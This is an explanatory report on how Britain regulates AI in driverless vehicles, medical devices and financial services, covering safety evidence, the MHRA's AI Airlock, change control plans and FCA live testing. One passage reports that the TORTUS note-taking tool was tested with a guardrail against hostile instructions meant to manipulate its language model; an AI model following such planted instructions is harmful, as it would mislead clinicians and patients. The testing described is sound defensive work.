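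In the United States, for example, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

### What evidence a developer must offer

The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) is the best available guide to the evidence officials will want. A developer submits a safety case, and the VCA audits the developer's processes, assesses the evidence and runs spot tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads.

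Each kind of test makes up for weaknesses in the others. In simulation, a developer can have a child run out from behind a parked van 10,000 times, changing the light and the car's speed, without endangering anyone. But a simulated child may not move like a real one, and a simulated camera may cope better with low sun than a real camera. The VCA therefore checks whether the simulations are credible. On a track, engineers can test the real car with a dummy, but in far fewer variations. On public roads, the car meets situations that nobody thought to simulate, but it rarely meets the most dangerous ones.

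It might seem simpler to drive the cars a very long way and count the deaths. In 2024 about 1,600 people died on the roads of Great Britain, where vehicles covered about 335 billion miles. That is roughly one death every 210 million miles. For simplicity, treat each death as a separate fatal crash, and call the average distance between them $D$. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average has a chance of

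$$e^{-n/D}$$

of driving $n$ miles without a fatal crash. To show with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than average, the developer must drive far enough for this chance to fall to 5%:

$$e^{-n/D} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n = D\ln 20 \approx 3D.$$

Three times 210 million is 630 million miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need nearly 13 years to cover that distance, and a fleet of a dozen would need more than a thousand years. One fatal crash would raise the required distance to about a billion miles. Even then, the result would show only that the cars were no worse than average, and the Act requires them to be better than that.

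The calculation also assumes the cars stay the same for the whole 630 million miles. A developer that updates its software every month can count miles driven on earlier versions only by assuming the new version is at least as safe, which is what it needs to show.

Road miles are more useful for studying injuries than deaths, because injuries are much more common. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven 56.7 million miles in the United States with nobody behind the wheel by January 2025, and its peer-reviewed research found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. This is good evidence that its cars injure fewer people on the roads where they operate, but much weaker evidence about deaths. A fleet with the average British death rate would have a 76% chance of driving that far without killing anyone. Waymo has driven much further since January 2025.

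It is also unclear how well American results apply to Britain. The London Assembly, in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), was "unconvinced" that they would carry over to London's complicated streets. One of its witnesses, Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless taxis arrived there, questioned the companies' safety claims.

### What happens after a software update

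Companies in the pilot scheme must notify the VCA before making certain changes to hardware or software. The VCA decides case by case which changes require notification, based on their likely effect on safety and security, and makes notification a condition of the company's permission to operate. For example, a company that wanted to retrain its pedestrian-detection software because its cars braked late for people carrying umbrellas would almost certainly have to notify the VCA. A company changing the colour scheme of its passenger screen would be unlikely to need to.

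The company would then need to test more than how the software handles umbrellas, because retraining can improve one ability and weaken another. It would have to revise every part of its safety case that relied on the old detector, and the VCA might want to repeat some of its spot tests. The Department for Transport gives no deadline for the VCA to respond to a notification. If the company also wanted to change the service, for example by moving into a new area, it might need DVSA to vary its passenger permit.

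Once the full Act is in force, the company will be responsible for making sure that an updated car still passes the self-driving test, and the Transport Secretary will decide whether to change the authorisation. The department has not settled the details of authorisation, and in June 2026 it promised a further consultation on them. The most important of these details may be how updates are treated. Companies will be slow to release safety fixes if every update needs a full reassessment, but letting them judge all their own updates could gradually turn an authorised car into one that no official has examined. Officials could avoid both problems by agreeing in advance what a company may change, as some regulators do for medical software.

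### The timetable and the 2026 pilots

The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, spent four years reviewing the subject and reported in January 2022. The Act became law on 20 May 2024. The trade press reported then that self-driving vehicles would be on British roads by 2026, but Van Fleet World's *Self-driving vehicles to be on British roads by 2026* quoted a lawyer who pointed out that much of the Act's effect would have to wait for secondary legislation.

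Implementing the Act has taken a long time. The Department for Transport asked for evidence on the safety principles in summer 2025, and on much of the remaining framework that December. Its consultation on the draft principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to *Automated vehicles* (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026). CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* puts full implementation in the second half of 2027, more than three years after the Act became law.

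The government did not want passenger services to wait that long, so it brought part of the Act forward. Since 15 May 2026, companies have been able to apply for permits to run driverless taxis and buses. A driverless taxi needs three permissions:

- an order from the VCA exempting it from rules that assume a driver is present
- a place on the official list of self-driving vehicles, under an Act of 2018
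- a passenger permit from DVSA, which also needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority

Transport for London (TfL) is the licensing authority in London. Pilot permits last at most 12 to 18 months, while permits under the full system can last five years, according to Jones Day's *Driverless vehicles on British roads operating under the self-driving pilot scheme* (2026). Companies must report collisions and other serious incidents within 24 hours, and can lose their permission to operate if they break its conditions.

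London's first service avoided this process. On 3 September, Uber and Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, began carrying paying passengers in cars that TfL had licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that every car has a licensed driver, who must be ready to intervene and is legally responsible for the journey. These cars do not travel autonomously under the Act's definition, because someone is watching the road. The service launched with 12 cars, on an app with 45,000 other drivers.

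Waymo also wants to carry passengers in London, and Uber and Lyft have announced plans to test cars made by the Chinese company Baidu there. But in early September no operator in London had completed the first stage of the driverless permit process. Uber and Wayve's cars still had drivers at the start of November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

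### Is the delay worth it?

The government had promised driverless taxis in London by spring 2026. When they failed to appear, anonymous sources told the *Financial Times* that TfL was to blame for not producing the guidelines companies needed. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, found that the causes were more complicated and included infighting at TfL and the limits of the technology. Still, the complaint about guidelines has some force, because companies can't design a service to meet unpublished criteria. The London Assembly noted in October that TfL had promised guidance on when it would consent to a service but had not given a date.

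Supporters of faster deployment also argue that delay leads to preventable deaths. Human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in Great Britain in 2020, and software doesn't get drunk or tired. The number of deaths depends on how many cars are delayed. A fleet of 1,000 taxis might drive 50 million miles a year, and ordinary traffic causes about a quarter of a death on average over that distance. Delaying the taxis for a year would therefore lead to very few extra deaths, even if they never killed anyone. But if self-driving cars did a tenth of all British driving at half the usual death rate, they would prevent about 80 deaths a year. Delaying a small pilot therefore affects road deaths mainly if it also delays widespread use.

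The case for settling liability first is that someone has to be responsible for a crash when there is no driver. The 2018 Act already requires insurers to compensate people injured by listed self-driving vehicles, so victims don't have to sue a software company. But compensation doesn't settle who should be responsible for a traffic offence, or who must fix the fault before it injures someone else. These questions would be much harder to settle after a million people had bought the cars.

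But Parliament answered most of them in 2024, so they explain little of the delay since then. Publishing TfL's criteria and setting a deadline for the VCA's decisions would save companies time without lowering the safety standard.

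## Medical AI and the AI Airlock

Much medical software in Britain needs no official approval, unlike driverless cars, which will all need it. Whether a medical AI product needs outside examination depends mainly on what its maker says it is for. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the rules. Since 2024 it has also run the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox in which it works with developers to find where rules written for unchanging products fail.

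### When software is a medical device

Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or monitoring disease. An app that counts steps to encourage exercise is not a medical device, but it becomes one if its maker starts advertising it as a way to detect heart failure, even if the code stays the same. These rules apply in Great Britain, while Northern Ireland follows EU regulations.

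The intended purpose also determines the risk class. Makers of devices in Class I, the lowest, assess their own products, declare that the products meet the requirements and register them with the MHRA. Makers of Class IIa, IIb and III devices must go to an approved body, an independent organisation that the MHRA has designated to assess devices. It examines the maker's evidence and procedures, and issues a certificate if they are satisfactory. Tests on samples such as blood or tissue have separate classes, but makers of the lower-risk tests can also assess their own products.

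The device class of diagnostic software can depend on whether it allows "direct diagnosis". This was easier to judge when software only gave numbers. A chatbot that tells a patient they appear to have iron deficiency anaemia is probably diagnosing, but one that says their haemoglobin is low may lead the patient to buy the same iron tablets. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) includes a similar example and reports that developers and outside experts were still unsure where diagnosis begins.

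A maker that describes its product modestly may therefore avoid outside assessment. The MHRA's expert advisers pointed out that nobody verifies the stated purpose of a Class I device when it enters the market. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in September 2025 to advise on new rules, shared this worry. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that many makers declare their AI products Class I, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the risks.

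Latham & Watkins' *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* explains that draft regulations published in May 2026 would generally keep software in Class I in Great Britain, although the EU currently puts it in Class IIa. A hospital that buys a Class I triage tool can't treat the tool's registration as evidence of independent testing.

### Approving a product that keeps changing

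An approved body assesses a device in its current form. If the maker later changes the device significantly, the maker must notify the approved body, which may need to reassess it. That is tolerable for an infusion pump that hardly changes in ten years, but an AI developer may want to retrain its model every few months. The guidance on which changes are significant is old, and many makers consult newer EU guidance instead. Approved bodies are still working out how to apply the principles to AI, so makers often have to ask about each change separately.

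Panakeia, which makes software that examines slides of bowel cancer tissue, compared two versions of its product for the Airlock. For version 1.1, it had improved the quality of its data and optimised the model. The new version performed better, but its purpose, clinical claims and risk class were unchanged. Panakeia concluded that the existing rules could handle such an update in principle, but that makers needed clearer guidance. Without it, companies may resubmit a whole product for a modest improvement, or release a change that needed review.

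Products built on general-purpose language models are even harder to assure, because a supplier's update to the model can change the product without any action by the product's maker. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, told a parliamentary inquiry in June 2026 that medical regulators had traditionally assumed a very long development time, and that AI develops much faster.

### What the Airlock tested

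The Airlock's pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort*, the agency chose five products, but Lenus Health withdrew its tool for predicting risks to patients with chronic lung disease from the pilot. Of the remaining four, Philips's product used generative AI to write the concluding summary of a radiologist's report. Another suggested treatments to doctors after searching a verified collection of medical knowledge, and gave no answer if it found too little. The MHRA wanted to know whether restricting a language model in this way made it easier to regulate.

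Phase 2 ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with money from the Department of Health and Social Care and support from the Regulatory Innovation Office. The MHRA received 51 applications and chose seven products:

| Product and maker | What it does | Main regulatory question |
|---|---|---|
| TORTUS (Tortus AI) | Drafts notes of consultations | When does note-taking start to influence clinical decisions? |
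| Nu and Aegis (Numan) | Talks to and monitors people who are losing weight | When does wellness support become a medical device? |
| Safe Summarisation (NHS England) | Summarises hospital stays when patients go home | Can an NHS data platform support monitoring and updates? |
| Eye2Gene | Detects genetic eye diseases | How can a maker monitor software for rare diseases? |
| DeepX AI (DeepX Health) | Sorts skin lesions by cancer risk | How can a maker find and fix worse results on some skin tones? |
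| PANProfiler Colorectal (Panakeia) | Examines slides of bowel cancer tissue | Which measures of accuracy suit AI, and how can results agree between laboratories? |
| Octopath | Examines tissue slides for cancer | Can one method evaluate many algorithms, and how should makers manage retraining? |

TORTUS, Safe Summarisation and PANProfiler were tested in more than one environment. The other four were tested only by simulation, in workshops where regulators, developers and other experts discussed realistic cases. Being accepted into the Airlock does not mean a product has been approved. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the developers did all the testing and analysis themselves, though the MHRA helped choose the questions and methods. The results are therefore closer to a company's own tests than to third-party assurance.

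Some cases in the workshops were still difficult. Numan's product combined clinical test results, a long memory of each user and personal advice. Each feature might be low-risk alone, but to participants the combination looked like a medical device. Participants gave weight to disclaimers when they discussed claims in the abstract, but cared much more about what a product did once they saw how it worked.

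Octopath reported finding 32% more dividing cells than human pathologists. Chemical staining suggested that many of the extra cells were dividing. If so, a test that treated the pathologists' answers as correct would count these correct detections as errors.

Developers and the MHRA worked together for only six months of Phase 2. Technical experts in the programme thought that testing should last six to twelve months. Longer testing might produce better evidence, but the supplier of the underlying language model could easily release a new version in the meantime.

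Woodnewton, a research agency that evaluated Phase 2, found that participants were very satisfied with how the MHRA had run it. They most consistently asked for clearer guidance that applied beyond their own products. Satisfaction is a weak measure of success because it doesn't show whether patients got safer products or got them sooner.

Phase 3 has three years of funding from April 2026 and focuses on monitoring products in use and managing changes to them. Applications opened in October, with the first group due to be chosen in November. On 23 November the MHRA and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments for the NHS, added a sandbox for mental health products. *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (MHRA, 2026) cites research in which 37% of adults had used a chatbot for help with their mental health or wellbeing. Device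 rules may cover only some of these chatbots.

### A note-taking tool under test

TORTUS listens to a consultation and drafts the notes with a language model. It helps with paperwork if it only records what people said, but if it adds a likely diagnosis, it may influence treatment and belong in a higher risk class. Tortus AI wanted to know which functions would put the product in the higher class, and whether technical safeguards could keep it out.

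The company tested two safeguards in a virtual environment and then in a shadow run, in which software processes real data in the background. One, called the Shell, finds and removes hallucinations (statements the model has made up). It worked consistently in both settings. The other, the Context Guardrail, blocks attempts to manipulate the model with hostile instructions. It significantly reduced out-of-scope content in the virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use, because real users weren't trying to manipulate the software.

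With guardrails active, Tortus still detected possible out-of-scope content in 20% of real notes, down from about 39% without them. The improvement probably came from the Shell or some other safeguard, since the Context Guardrail did so little. Out-of-scope content is not necessarily false or dangerous, but 20% is a lot for a product whose legal status depends on staying within its purpose.

TORTUS achieved a precision of 0.989 in real use, which means that about 11 in every 1,000 items it produced were wrong. Some of the MHRA's advisers wanted fewer than one error in 100, though clinicians admitted that they couldn't guarantee 99% accuracy in their own notes. To see what the score might mean for a whole note, suppose that it refers to individual statements, that a note contains 30 of them and that errors are independent. The chance of a note with no errors is then

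$$0.989^{30} \approx 0.72,$$

so more than a quarter of notes would contain at least one. Most of these errors might be trivial, but a note that left out a penicillin allergy could kill someone. Experts in the programme therefore preferred to combine the frequency of errors with their severity.

Doctors are supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but workshop participants warned that they may check less carefully as they come to trust it, which makes the remaining errors harder to catch. Developers could watch for this by measuring how long doctors spend reviewing each note and how much they edit it, though a quick review may just mean the note was good.

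After Phase 2, the MHRA recommended updating its guidance on when software counts as a device. It has also published guidance on note-taking tools, though it is unclear whether the TORTUS trial influenced that guidance. As HTN reports, a tool is not a medical device if its maker intends it solely to transcribe or summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. This makes it clearer to suppliers whether their tools are devices. The UK government's 2025 announcement, *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*, named AI assistants for doctors as a technology that regulatory uncertainty was holding back.

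But the guidance relies on what the maker intends a tool to do, and the TORTUS results suggest that a language model can do more than that. Tools that only take notes also fall outside the MHRA's remit, so the MHRA can only advise users to think carefully about deploying them safely. NHS clinicians already use voice tools to save time. Where device rules don't apply, much of the checking falls to hospitals and GP surgeries, which may not have the staff for it. In this respect, use has outpaced independent assurance, although the notes may still be better than those doctors type when they are tired at the end of the day.

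### Change plans agreed in advance

Makers of higher-risk devices may soon be able to have planned updates assessed in advance. A predetermined change control plan sets out the changes a maker expects to make, how it will test them and how it will control their release. The approved body examines the plan along with the original product, and updates that stay within the plan need no new assessment.

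NHS England's plan for Safe Summarisation covers changes to prompts, reference data, monitoring settings and the underlying language model. It specifies what can trigger each change and what evidence the team needs, and it requires a person to sign off. Before making a change, the team checks measures such as how often the summaries contain hallucinations or leave something out, and the change doesn't go ahead if the results miss the agreed thresholds. The team tracks the same measures in daily use, so evidence from real patients can also halt an update. Replacing the language model with another from the same family might be a minor change, while moving to one that reasons differently might be a major one.

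British law had no formal provision for these plans during Phase 2. The draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations would introduce them. The MHRA published the draft on 8 May 2026, according to Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* (2026). Medilink South West's *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026* explains that makers would also need sound quality management, risk management and data from use. The provisions would apply only to products that an approved body oversees. This would exclude Class I software, but its makers have less need of a plan because no approved body assesses their updates.

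How much change a plan should allow is harder to settle. DeepX's case favours generous limits. If monitoring showed that its software missed more cancers on dark skin, a long reassessment would delay the fix for the patients it served worst. But retraining could improve results for one group and worsen them for another. British data on darker skin are also limited, so the company might have to rely on foreign or synthetic images. Eye2Gene wanted to add genes as researchers learned more about them. Octopath made a more ambitious proposal to extend a model to new types of cancer without repeating the full validation. The MHRA thought this might be feasible within a plan but needed more work.

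DeepX also explored whether a plan could gradually reduce the number of results that a clinician had to confirm. Patients would lose one of their main protections, even though the model might not change. The MHRA concluded from cases like this that a change's technical type is a poor guide to its importance.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a triage tool detects 92% of emergencies, and its plan permits any update that lowers the rate by no more than one percentage point. Ten updates could lower the rate to 82% without any one of them exceeding the limit. The approved body could prevent this by requiring the maker to compare every update with the version the body originally assessed.

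A reasonable rule would let makers repair and retrain a product for the same job, but require them to return to the approved body before extending it to another disease or removing a doctor's check. That would be stricter than Octopath's proposal but much faster than reassessing every update. The MHRA has promised draft guidance on managing changes by December 2026.

### Monitoring after sale

Regulations made in 2024 strengthened manufacturers' duties to monitor their devices in use. The regulations work best for failures that people notice, such as a pump that stops. A model that slowly gets worse at finding cancers may never cause an incident that anybody recognises. The MHRA acknowledged that manufacturers lack clear instructions on what to measure, how often, and which results should worry them.

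Octopath presented a model with a sensitivity of about 91%, meaning that it found 91% of the real cases, but the figure varied notably from week to week. Octopath's explanation was that the mix of patients had changed. Chance also causes variation, especially in small samples. If the true sensitivity is $p$ and a hospital confirms $n$ real cases, the standard error of the measured sensitivity is

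$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With a sensitivity of 91% and 25 cases, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, so the measured figure could be 11 points off by chance, even if the device's performance had not changed. Eye2Gene will always have this problem, because its diseases are rare and genetic tests often fail to confirm them. With 100,000 cases, the standard error is only 0.09 points, so a fall of 0.3 points would be statistically significant but might make little difference to patients. The MHRA therefore wants makers to justify their thresholds on clinical as well as statistical grounds.

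Evaluating language models takes more of clinicians' time. Software can score thousands of summaries for completeness or readability, and a second language model can act as a judge. The Safe Summarisation team found that such a judge was not enough on its own, so clinicians still have to check the scores.

More monitoring also means more work for regulators. The MHRA's recommendations after Phase 2 include making sure it has enough capacity for any additional monitoring. In *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, the UK government accepted "in principle" that the MHRA needs a long-term funding commitment. Approved bodies would save time if change plans replaced repeat assessments. But if ministers moved many AI products out of Class I, approved bodies would have to assess products that now need no outside check, and makers could wait longer unless the bodies hired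 more assessors.

### The National Commission and the government's response

The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current rules were sufficient to ensure safety and performance (HTN, *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*, 2026). Critics of the rules were probably more likely to respond. The Health Foundation, a charity, also held workshops with 78 members of the public. The participants' top priority was accuracy, and they saw human oversight as a critical condition for using AI.

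The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The most ambitious is staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to L-plates for learner drivers. Hospitals would use a new product under close supervision while its maker gathered evidence for fuller authorisation. The TORTUS trial gives a good reason to try this, since a safeguard that did well in virtual tests made no significant difference in real use. However, the first patients would bear more of the risk, and the supervision would depend on clinicians having time to check the results. Staged authorisation would also need a deadline, or products with weak evidence could stay in supervised use for years.

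The Commission also wants to require more than self-registration for some Class I products and to let the public look up safety information about particular devices. The MHRA can already order the recall of a dangerous device, but the Commission wants stronger enforcement, including fines for makers that break the law. It says contracts between makers and hospitals should set out who controls which risks, so that frontline staff aren't left responsible for everything after deployment. Jennifer Dixon, the Health Foundation's chief executive, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the necessary scale.

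The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. Alastair Denniston, the eye doctor who chaired the Commission, was "delighted", according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026). But the commitments in MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) are more cautious than full acceptance suggests. The government will "explore" staged authorisation, and the MHRA will begin consulting in 2027 on which AI products count as devices and which class they belong in. A timetable for all 44 recommendations is due by spring 2027, about eighteen months after the Commission began work. At the pace METR measured in November, the time horizon of the best AI models would double five times in those eighteen months.

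As part of its wider strategy, the MHRA aims to set a global standard for regulating medical AI by 2030, according to *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026). Until the new rules take effect, manufacturers have to comply with the 2002 Regulations.

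## AI in banking and insurance

A bank that builds an AI system to approve loans or catch fraud mostly checks the system itself, whereas the maker of a higher-risk medical device needs a certificate from an outside body before selling it. Regulators supervise how well the bank runs its checks. The FCA oversees the treatment of customers and the conduct of markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the financial system as a whole.

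These bodies have written very few rules about AI, although more than 75% of UK financial firms use it, with insurers and international banks prominent among them, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*.

### Existing duties instead of AI rules

The case for few rules is much like the case for HSE's general duties. A rule about one kind of model may be out of date by the time a regulator has consulted on it, but a duty to treat customers well still applies when the firm adopts something new. The FCA told the prime minister that it would avoid additional regulations for AI and rely on existing frameworks. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, defended a similar approach that focuses on outcomes and treats all technologies alike.

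*The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT* (Breeden and Woods, 2026), a reply to the ministers' January request for AI plans, describes roundtables held with banks and insurers in late 2025. Most participants saw no need yet for detailed AI rules. This is decent evidence that the existing duties don't stop firms from using AI, but weaker evidence that the duties protect customers, because the participants worked for the firms that any new rules would bind.

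To see how the duties work, suppose a bank offers an AI agent that moves customers' spare cash into savings, pays their bills and renews their insurance without asking them each time. At renewal, the agent switches a customer who lives beside a river to a home insurance policy that costs £80 less but doesn't cover floods.

The Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. If a bank's AI agent chooses insurance without flood cover for someone who lives beside a river, the harm is easy to foresee. HFW's *AI in financial services* explains that the duty applies whether a person or an AI system made the decision, so the bank is still responsible. It should test before launch whether the agent compares cover as well as price, and check afterwards what happens to customers. If it doesn't, the FCA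 can make it compensate customers, stop it from offering the agent and fine it.

The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives personally accountable for parts of the business. If a bank's AI agent broke the FCA's rules, the FCA could act against the executive in charge of the agent for not taking reasonable steps to prevent the breach. It is hard to say what steps are reasonable when another company built the underlying model and nobody at the bank can fully explain its decisions.

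Model risk management is the closest of the four duties to AI assurance. In its 2023 principles, the PRA expects a bank to list its models, rank them by importance, have people who did not build a model validate it, and monitor it in use. An agent that spends customers' money would presumably rank high. The PRA wrote the principles for banks, so they don't cover an insurer's pricing model. They also suit a credit-scoring formula better than an agent, because customers can phrase a request to an agent in thousands of ways. In October 2025 the PRA discussed validation, monitoring and explainability with the chief risk officers of some of the largest firms.

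Operational resilience rules require a firm to identify its most important services, set a limit on tolerable disruption to each, and show that it can stay within that limit in severe but plausible conditions. If the agent's supplier goes offline on the day the rent is due, the bank may need another way to make the payment.

None of this requires the FCA to examine the agent before launch. The duties also apply only to firms that the FCA or PRA regulates. A customer could give the same instructions to a general-purpose assistant made by a technology company, and that company might owe no such duty.

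### How much testing would the agent need?

For simple mistakes, the bank could test the agent much faster than a developer can test a driverless car. Suppose the bank wants 95% confidence that the agent sends fewer than one payment in 10,000 to the wrong place. If errors are independent, the calculation is the same as for fatal crashes, and the agent must make

$$10{,}000 \times \ln 20 \approx 30{,}000$$

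payments without an error. A trial with 5,000 customers who each make 20 payments a month would produce that many in about nine days. The bank could afford to repeat such a trial after every significant update to the model.

The flood policy is a harder case because nobody will notice the mistake until there is a flood. The agent carried out the switch correctly, and the customer saved £80. Bad pension advice can take thirty years to show. For decisions like these, the bank has to pay experts to review a sample of the agent's choices, and the experts may disagree with each other. A bank could become falsely confident if it treated the results of fast payment tests as evidence about the agent's advice.

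### The FCA's sandbox and live tests

The FCA helps firms test AI at two stages. Its Supercharged Sandbox, launched in 2025 with the chip maker Nvidia, is for firms still experimenting with AI. AI Live Testing is for firms ready to use a system in real markets.

Live testing is voluntary. To take part, a firm must be active in UK financial markets, have a working proof of concept and win a place through a competition, as A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service* (2025) explains. The FCA planned for two groups of about five to ten firms, according to its *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper* (2025). Each firm works with FCA staff and Advai, a British company that specialises in automated AI assurance. They help the firm decide how to evaluate its AI system, who should be responsible for it, how to control its risks and how to monitor it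 once customers are using it.

The FCA also planned to explore "output-driven validation", which judges a system by its results. This suits language models, whose inner workings are hard to explain, but it works best where a wrong result is easy to recognise.

The first group began in October 2025. It included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and concentrated on retail uses such as financial advice and help with debt, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing*. The second group started testing in April 2026 and has until the end of the year. Its eight members are Barclays, Experian, UBS, GoCardless, Lloyds Banking Group (through Scottish Widows), Aereve, Coadjute and Palindrome. The Paypers reports that their products include investment support, explanations of credit scores, identity checks, detection of money laundering, and agents that make payments,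 which are similar to the household agent above.

The FCA gives participants in the programme advice and technical help, but it does not approve or certify their systems, and they stay responsible for what happens to their customers. A bank that advertised its AI agent as "tested by the FCA" would mislead people, who might reasonably think the FCA had certified it.

Other firms have learned little from the programme so far. The feedback statement of September 2025 summarised 67 responses to the FCA's proposal. Respondents welcomed it but worried about explaining and validating models, the quality of data, and how little suppliers disclose. The FCA promised a report on good and poor practice in 2026, and an evaluation of the live tests in the first quarter of 2027, up to a year after the second group began. Publishing anonymous findings during the tests would be more useful to the hundreds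 of firms that didn't get a place. It would also help in judging whether the testing finds serious faults or mainly helps well-prepared firms complete their documentation.

### The Treasury Committee's criticism

In January 2026, the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of a "wait and see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The committee asked the FCA to explain, before 2027, what its consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI, and how well senior managers must understand the systems they are responsible for. It also called on the FCA and the Bank to run AI-specific stress tests (Reuters, *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*, 2026).

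In a stress test, regulators invent a crisis and have firms work out how they would cope. An AI version might involve a false news story that leads many firms' trading agents to sell the same bonds within minutes. Ordinary checks on each firm's model can miss this kind of danger. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 10% chance of selling a bond on a given day. On average 1,000 will sell. If $n$ is the number of agents, $p$ the chance that each sells and $\rho$ the correlation between any two agents' decisions, the standard deviation of the number of sellers is

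$$\sqrt{np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}.$$

If the agents decide independently, $\rho$ is zero and the standard deviation is 30, so the number of sellers is almost always between 900 and 1,100. If they run on similar models and $\rho$ is only 0.1, the standard deviation is about 950. On some days hardly any agents sell, and on others several thousand do. Each firm could test its own agent thoroughly and find that it sells one day in ten, as intended.

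### The Bank's reply and the tests since

Breeden replied to the Committee on 1 April, rejecting the phrase "wait and see" and pointing to the model risk principles, regular meetings with firms, and the AI Consortium, a forum that the Bank and the FCA had set up with industry in May 2025. Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable, and said that the Bank was analysing AI scenarios, building them into its cyber and operational tests, and working with foreign authorities on simulations of trading agents that move together. But Breeden did not commit the Bank to a separate AI stress test or set a date for one.

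The Bank's evidence suggested that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, though Breeden accepted that the risks could grow rapidly. It is unclear whether the Bank would notice in time, because one of its main sources is a survey of firms that it runs with the FCA every two years. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the time horizon of the best models would grow about a hundredfold between one survey and the next. However, the Bank also talks to firms between surveys, and the Financial Policy Committee has asked for more work on agents in payments and markets.

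By July the concern had shifted towards cyberattacks. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey (2026), wrote to the Treasury Committee that the Bank was still working to add AI scenarios to its tests. The Financial Policy Committee had used three scenarios to consider how attackers and defenders might fare, but Bailey did not report a completed AI stress test. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported that the Bank was also exploring "kill switches" for trading. Such a switch would give someone a way to act on a bad result, which a stress test alone doesn't provide.

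Bailey also said that AI's success at finding software weaknesses could create a problem for banks. Anthropic said that by 22 May its Claude Mythos Preview model had found 23,019 possible weaknesses in open-source software. Fixing weaknesses makes banks safer, but every fix changes a working system, and a rushed fix can stop payments for a day. Banks therefore have to test far more changes in less time, even if no criminal ever attacks them. The Bank is considering whether critical services should have stronger backups, such as a stand-in facility to provide a minimum level of service, or the ability to rebuild systems from scratch in isolation.

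### The Mills Review

The FCA addressed consumers most fully in *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), written by its executive director Sheldon Mills and published on 6 July. Mills expects people and firms to delegate more decisions to AI that can start and carry out transactions within agreed limits. Research for the FCA, cited by Lewis Silkin (2026), suggests that about a fifth of UK adults are likely to use such AI, although consumers also worry about control and how to get redress.

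CMS's *The Mills Review* reports that Mills found the existing framework broadly sound but likely to come under strain as AI becomes more autonomous. The seven recommendations include expanding the FCA's AI Lab, monitoring the move to autonomous models, and adapting the boundary between regulated and unregulated services. This boundary matters to customers who use a technology company's assistant instead of a bank's. The FCA will review it within three to six months, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, while the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime will not change.

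In the foreword to *The Mills Review*, Mills also calls for the FCA to have its own AI tools to detect risks that spread across firms. This is a sensible response to the trading example, since no single firm can see the correlation. The finding that the framework is sound deserves more caution, because an FCA executive reached it at the request of the FCA's board, and the FCA welcomed the review while crediting its own principles-based approach with helping it keep pace. Mills nonetheless doubted that full autonomy would fit the framework well, which is a significant concession from someone inside the FCA.

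### Reliance on a few suppliers

Firms can also fail together because they share a supplier. In October 2025 a cloud computing outage affected many financial firms at once, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. A 2023 Act allows the Treasury to designate such suppliers as critical third parties, which lets the financial regulators oversee them directly.

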